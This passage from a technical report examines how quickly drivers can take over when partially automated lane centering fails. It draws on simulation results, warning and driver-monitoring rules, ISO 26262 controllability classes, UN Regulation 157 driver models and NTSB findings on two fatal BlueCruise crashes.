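| 3.0 s | 52.5% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% | 41.7% | 53.3% |

For steering faults, prevention rises slightly as the driver's reaction time increases from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds and again from 2.5 to 3.0 seconds, instead of falling steadily. There were about 120 runs for each fault and reaction time, so the second rise amounts to about five runs. With samples this small, two results near 50% can differ by about 13 percentage points by chance, and perhaps by more, because the runs repeated only 12 situations.

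The drop of almost 22 points between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is too large to dismiss in this way. In these simulations, reacting in 1.0 second instead of 1.5 prevented about 26 more accidents in 120 runs. Nothing comparable happened at 2.5 seconds, and making a slow driver half a second faster changed little.

#### Why the 2.5-second driver often succeeds

At first sight, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react should almost never prevent a lane departure, especially if those 2.5 seconds start only when the car is close to the line. If a centred car in a highway lane accelerates sideways from rest at 1 m/s², it comes within half a metre of the line after 0.69 seconds. A driver who starts reacting then acts at 3.19 seconds, almost two seconds after the car has crossed the line. The driver could keep the car inside the lane only if the sideways acceleration were no more than about 0.04 m/s², at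 which the car would take almost six seconds to reach the line.

Some of the faults may have been that gentle. Chen and colleagues changed the curve that openpilot planned to follow by 3%, which could turn the steering by up to 10 degrees but did not necessarily do so in every situation. They do not report how long the car took to leave its lane, so readers cannot check how many runs left the driver enough time. The driver also had longer than in the road-patch study, because Chen and colleagues counted an accident only when the car drove out of its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, which takes longer than touching the line.

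The driver may also have started reacting before the fault began. Even without a fault, the car came within half a metre of a lane line in four of the six driving scenarios, and within seven centimetres in one of them. If the driver was already reacting to that when the fault began, part of the 2.5 seconds had passed, so the driver's effective response time to the fault is shorter than the figure in the table.

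Braking accounts for some of the success too. With the 2.5-second driver, 58 of the 120 steering-fault runs ended without an accident, but the driver steered in only 50. Something other than steering therefore prevented the accident in at least eight runs, most likely braking for the slower car ahead. With no driver, automatic emergency braking prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by steering faults by stopping the car before it left the lane. The 3.5-second driver did no better. Some of the success in the table may therefore disappear on an empty road, where there is no other car to brake for.

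The trigger for the driver's reaction may be less dependable in a real attack. Chen and colleagues changed the planned path directly, which need not disturb the system's estimate of where the lane lines are. In the Camry trials in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the attack corrupted the detected lane lines, and the lane departure warning never came. A simulated driver who reacts only to that warning, or to the system's own estimate of the distance to the line, would never start to react, although a real driver could still notice the drift by looking at the road.

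## What warnings, driver monitoring and official rules add to the margin

A lane departure warning can alert a driver who has not noticed a drift, and driver monitoring makes it less likely that the driver is looking elsewhere when a fault begins. Both help inattentive drivers most and give an attentive driver little extra time when the car drifts quickly. Official rules require or reward both, but none of the rules examined below sets 2.5 seconds as the time a driver needs to take back the steering.

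### Warnings that share the lane detector

A lane departure warning depends on detecting the lane line. If it uses the same detector as the steering, one error can disable both.

If the detector mistakes the left line of the next lane for that of the car's own lane, and lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the software places the left edge 3.6 metres too far away. It then steers left, towards the middle of what looks like one very wide lane. When the car reaches the real line, the software still measures 3.6 metres of room on that side, so the warning does not trigger. The warning failed for a similar reason in the Camry trials of the road-patch attack.

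UN Regulation 171 requires partially automated cars to have automatic emergency braking and a system that either warns of lane departures or prevents them. While active, the automation must not suppress emergency braking, but it may suppress emergency steering functions if their own regulations allow it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, is stricter on this point. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives a car full marks for safety features only if the driver cannot use the automation with lane departure warning or prevention switched off. These requirements ensure that the warning is present and switched on, but the warning does not help if it relies on a false lane line.

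A second camera with its own software would catch errors peculiar to the first detector, but glare or misleading marks on the road could make both fail. Other sources of information fail for different reasons. Becker and colleagues list radar, sonar, laser sensors, satellite positioning and road maps among the possible inputs to lane centering. Radar can detect a guardrail regardless of the paint, but not every road has one. A map does not depend on the paint either, but it helps detect a drift only if the car can locate itself to within a few tens of centimetres.

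The benefit of a warning based on a second sensor depends on how many causes of failure the two sensors share. Suppose the lane detector makes 100 dangerous errors. A warning that uses the same detector may miss all of them, whereas a fully independent one that works 90% of the time misses ten. If half of the errors have a cause that also disables the second sensor, such as glare, the warning misses those 50 and another five.

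### How much time a warning gains

Even a reliable warning may come late. The two production cars that Li and colleagues tested warned the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane.

If a RAV4 in a highway lane accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared, a warning set to sound 36 centimetres before the line comes 0.87 seconds after the drift begins, and the car reaches the line at 1.21 seconds. A driver who steers 0.7 seconds after the warning, as disengaged drivers did in one study that Becker and colleagues cite, starts steering at 1.57 seconds. By then the car is half a metre over the line, and even firm steering (3 metres per second squared) stops the drift only at 0.9 metres. In that study, cars similarly strayed up to about a metre over the line despite a sound or vibration warning.

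The warning in this example would not help an attentive driver. Even the slowest driver in BMW's highway experiment steered about 1.4 seconds after the car began to move sideways, without any alert. A driver holding a phone might take 3.6 seconds to respond without the warning, and the car would move about 6.5 metres sideways in that time. If the warning prompted a response as quickly as in that study, this driver would act two seconds sooner.

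In a slow drift, the same warning can keep the car in its lane. If the car moves sideways at a steady 0.3 metres per second, the warning comes 1.2 seconds before it reaches the line, so a driver who needs 0.7 seconds to react has half a second left.

### How long a driver may look away

Driver monitoring is meant to catch lapses in attention before anything goes wrong. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, or a sensor checks for hands on the steering wheel, and the car alerts the driver if a lapse lasts too long. The table gives the latest times the rules allow, counted from the start of the lapse, and the timing of Ford's BlueCruise in the two cars the NTSB investigated.

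| Rule or system | First alert | Stronger alert | Car starts to slow or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 18 s |
| UN Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 15 s, or 20 s | 25 s, or 30 s |
| IIHS, good rating for reminders | 10 s | 20 s | 35 s, rated separately |
| IIHS, acceptable rating for reminders | 15 s | 30 s | 35 s, rated separately |
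| BlueCruise, eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s if the first alert was only visual | After further alerts |

The UN rule also requires the car to tell the driver to take over immediately, no later than 13 seconds after the driver looks away. In BlueCruise's second mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, the first hands-off warning came after 15 seconds, later than the UN rule would permit.

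The shortest limit in the table, five seconds, is twice the 2.5-second allowance. A car accelerating sideways at 0.24 metres per second squared takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the highway line and moves three metres in five seconds. If the drift began just as the driver looked away, the car would have to be moving sideways at less than about 0.15 metres per second to still be in its lane at the first alert.

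Drivers cannot rely on an inattention alert to interrupt a drift, but it can limit how much longer they look away. If a fault begins at a random moment during a five-second glance at a screen, the glance lasts another 2.5 seconds on average. A driver who then takes one second to respond starts steering an average of 3.5 seconds after the fault begins. If the alert comes only after ten seconds and the glance lasts until then, that average rises to six seconds. Lowering the alert limit from five seconds to three would save an average of one second, but only for glances that last until the alert. Drivers who feel the car move may look up sooner.

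#### Short glances that reset the timer

A limit on continuous inattention also misses drivers who keep looking away and back. The NTSB found that BlueCruise restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who kept looking away for just under five seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would never trigger an alert, despite watching the road only about 4% of the time.

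Something similar happened before the first of the two fatal Ford crashes, in San Antonio, Texas. The driver had been following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds before the crash he looked mostly at the centre screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in that time. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but those alerts did not keep his eyes on the road for long.

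When a crash is blamed on an inattentive driver, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the system failed to detect the inattention.

UN Regulation 171 also lets a look as short as 0.2 seconds count as renewed attention, but it requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or alerting the driver at once. The IIHS test of attention reminders would not reveal the problem in the Ford system, because the test driver looks down continuously until the test ends.

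In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. Ford had designed the monitoring system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment, and the NTSB found that it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars make that distinction and detect short distractions that add up over time. It also called for stronger federal performance standards for the safety features of partial automation.

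Both cars ran the first version of BlueCruise. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that by December 2026 the latest version was 1.4 and, according to Ford, drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free.

#### When the driver does not respond

Switching the automation off is a poor response to an inattentive driver because it could leave nobody steering. Becker and colleagues identified this danger, though they assumed that Level 2 lane centering would switch off, as some systems on the market did. UN Regulation 171 instead requires the car to come to a safe stop if the driver ignores the whole sequence of alerts. For a good emergency rating, IIHS requires the system to slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. The system must also keep steering until the driver has taken over.

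#### Rules for hands-free driving

The UN rules are moving towards longer hands-free driving. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed further changes to Regulation 171. According to the European Transport Safety Council's article *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the changes would let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. On motorways, drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres. The council, a road-safety organisation, considers the technology risky.

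According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that longer hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring these systems too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft and sent it for approval. A separate document from April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 01 series of amendments*, would let systems omit requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

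If the car drifts gradually, a driver who is watching the road may lose little time by having both hands off the wheel. But Garbacik and colleagues found that a sudden steering torque is harder to control without a hand on the wheel. If the rules no longer require hands on the wheel, the margin depends more on how well the car monitors the driver's eyes.

### The share of drivers who can control a failure

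ISO 26262 sorts hazards into four controllability classes by how many drivers could avoid harm, without assigning the driver a reaction time. C0 is for hazards that are controllable in general. In C1, at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm. In C2, between 90% and 99% can, and in C3, fewer than 90% can.

The class can greatly affect how rigorously engineers must design the system. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings, C1 leads to integrity level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

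These rules let us work out what Becker and colleagues assumed about drivers. They gave the highest ratings for both severity and exposure to a car that steers too little and leaves a divided highway at high speed. With an engaged driver, they assigned this hazard no more than level B. If severity and exposure stay the same, that implies a controllability of C1, which requires at least 99 in 100 engaged drivers to be able to control the car. With a disengaged driver, they rated the same situation C3. Their level D for too much steering implies C3 even with an engaged driver, so by the standard's figures more than one in ten engaged drivers might fail to control the car.

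To confirm with 95% confidence the assumption that at least 99% of drivers can handle a fault, 299 drivers would have to face it and all succeed. Showing the same for 90% would take 29 drivers. BMW's highway experiment analyzed 18 drivers, enough to support a share of only about 85%, even if all 18 count as successes.

Becker and colleagues cite two response times, about 0.7 and 10 seconds, which are too far apart to support any single allowance. They compared the notice of a failure to a lane departure warning, but a silent failure gives no notice. They also excluded perception errors that occur while the electronics work normally, for instance in poor light, so their analysis would not cover a lane detector fooled by the road surface, whatever integrity level the system met.

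### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems that do the whole driving task, at Level 3 or above. It includes reaction times in two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. Regulators use these models to judge which collisions a person could have prevented, and expect the automation to do at least as well. The models represent someone driving manually, not someone taking over from automation.

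The first model responds to a car cutting in from the next lane. Its response begins once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The model then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and 0.75 seconds for starting to brake, 1.15 seconds in all. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and reaches full braking 0.6 seconds later. The second model brakes in proportion to the danger, so it can start earlier and more gently.

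In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The recordings came from a large US study of everyday driving. The researchers removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and used a model to determine when it would brake.

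The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent enough and the second is too careful. They also note that the regulation gives no source for the first model's values.

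The selection of cases somewhat favours the human drivers. All 38 avoided a crash, and the sample excluded events in which distraction contributed. It also excluded drivers who steered instead of braking, because neither model can steer. The test shows that the models are poor substitutes for attentive drivers in these conflicts, but it gives no response time for steering.

When the first model's timing is applied to a lane drift, the result depends heavily on when the timing starts. If a supervising driver ignored the first 0.375 metres of movement in their own car, a drift of 1 metre per second squared would take 0.87 seconds to cover that distance before the 1.15 seconds began. The driver's first input would come at about two seconds, well after the car had reached the highway line. That total is closer to 2.5 seconds, but nearly half of it comes from the assumption about how much wandering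 a driver ignores.

UN Regulation 171 uses reaction delays only for other drivers and sets no reaction time in seconds for the driver of the partially automated car. When that car changes lanes automatically, the rule in effect allows a driver approaching from behind either 0.4 or 1.4 seconds before having to brake.

### What investigators found after crashes

The two Ford crashes show why a reaction time alone says little about inattentive drivers: neither driver responded at all.

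Other drivers had avoided the same stopped cars. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes to get past the stationary Honda. Her estimates to the NTSB of the time between her lane change and the crash ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Even in five seconds, the Ford would have covered about 167 metres at its speed of 74.7 mph.

Her estimates do not show how long the Ford driver could have seen the Honda. The crash happened at night, and she did not remember seeing any lights on the Honda, although a laboratory examination found that a brake or parking light was on at impact. The Ford driver told police that he saw only "a black thing". He later told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road, but the record of his gaze contradicts this.

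The car's camera recordings could not have answered the question, because Ford's system is designed to save images from only the last two seconds before a crash, which is less than the 2.5-second allowance. In the San Antonio crash it saved none, and Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power too suddenly.

In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford reacted in time to swerve around the two stationary cars, but then lost control of her car and hit the barriers beside the road.

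Ford told the NTSB that its adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. At such speeds, the sensors can mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars, and sudden, unnecessary braking would endanger the traffic behind. Ford also said that it would not expect automatic emergency brakes of that generation to recognize a stationary car in such conditions, and that its approach to false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry. This trade-off reduced the risk of false braking but left an inattentive driver as the only safeguard against a hazard the system was unlikely to detect.

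Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas, which could lead to a recall. The investigation began with crashes in which Tesla's self-driving feature did not warn drivers to take over when fog or other conditions made it hard to see. Tesla now calls the feature Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after regulators and safety experts complained that the original name was misleading because drivers must always watch the road.

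In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator hard. According to Condon, this suggests that the software was not to blame. A study that timed only the driver's first input would have counted that press as a takeover.
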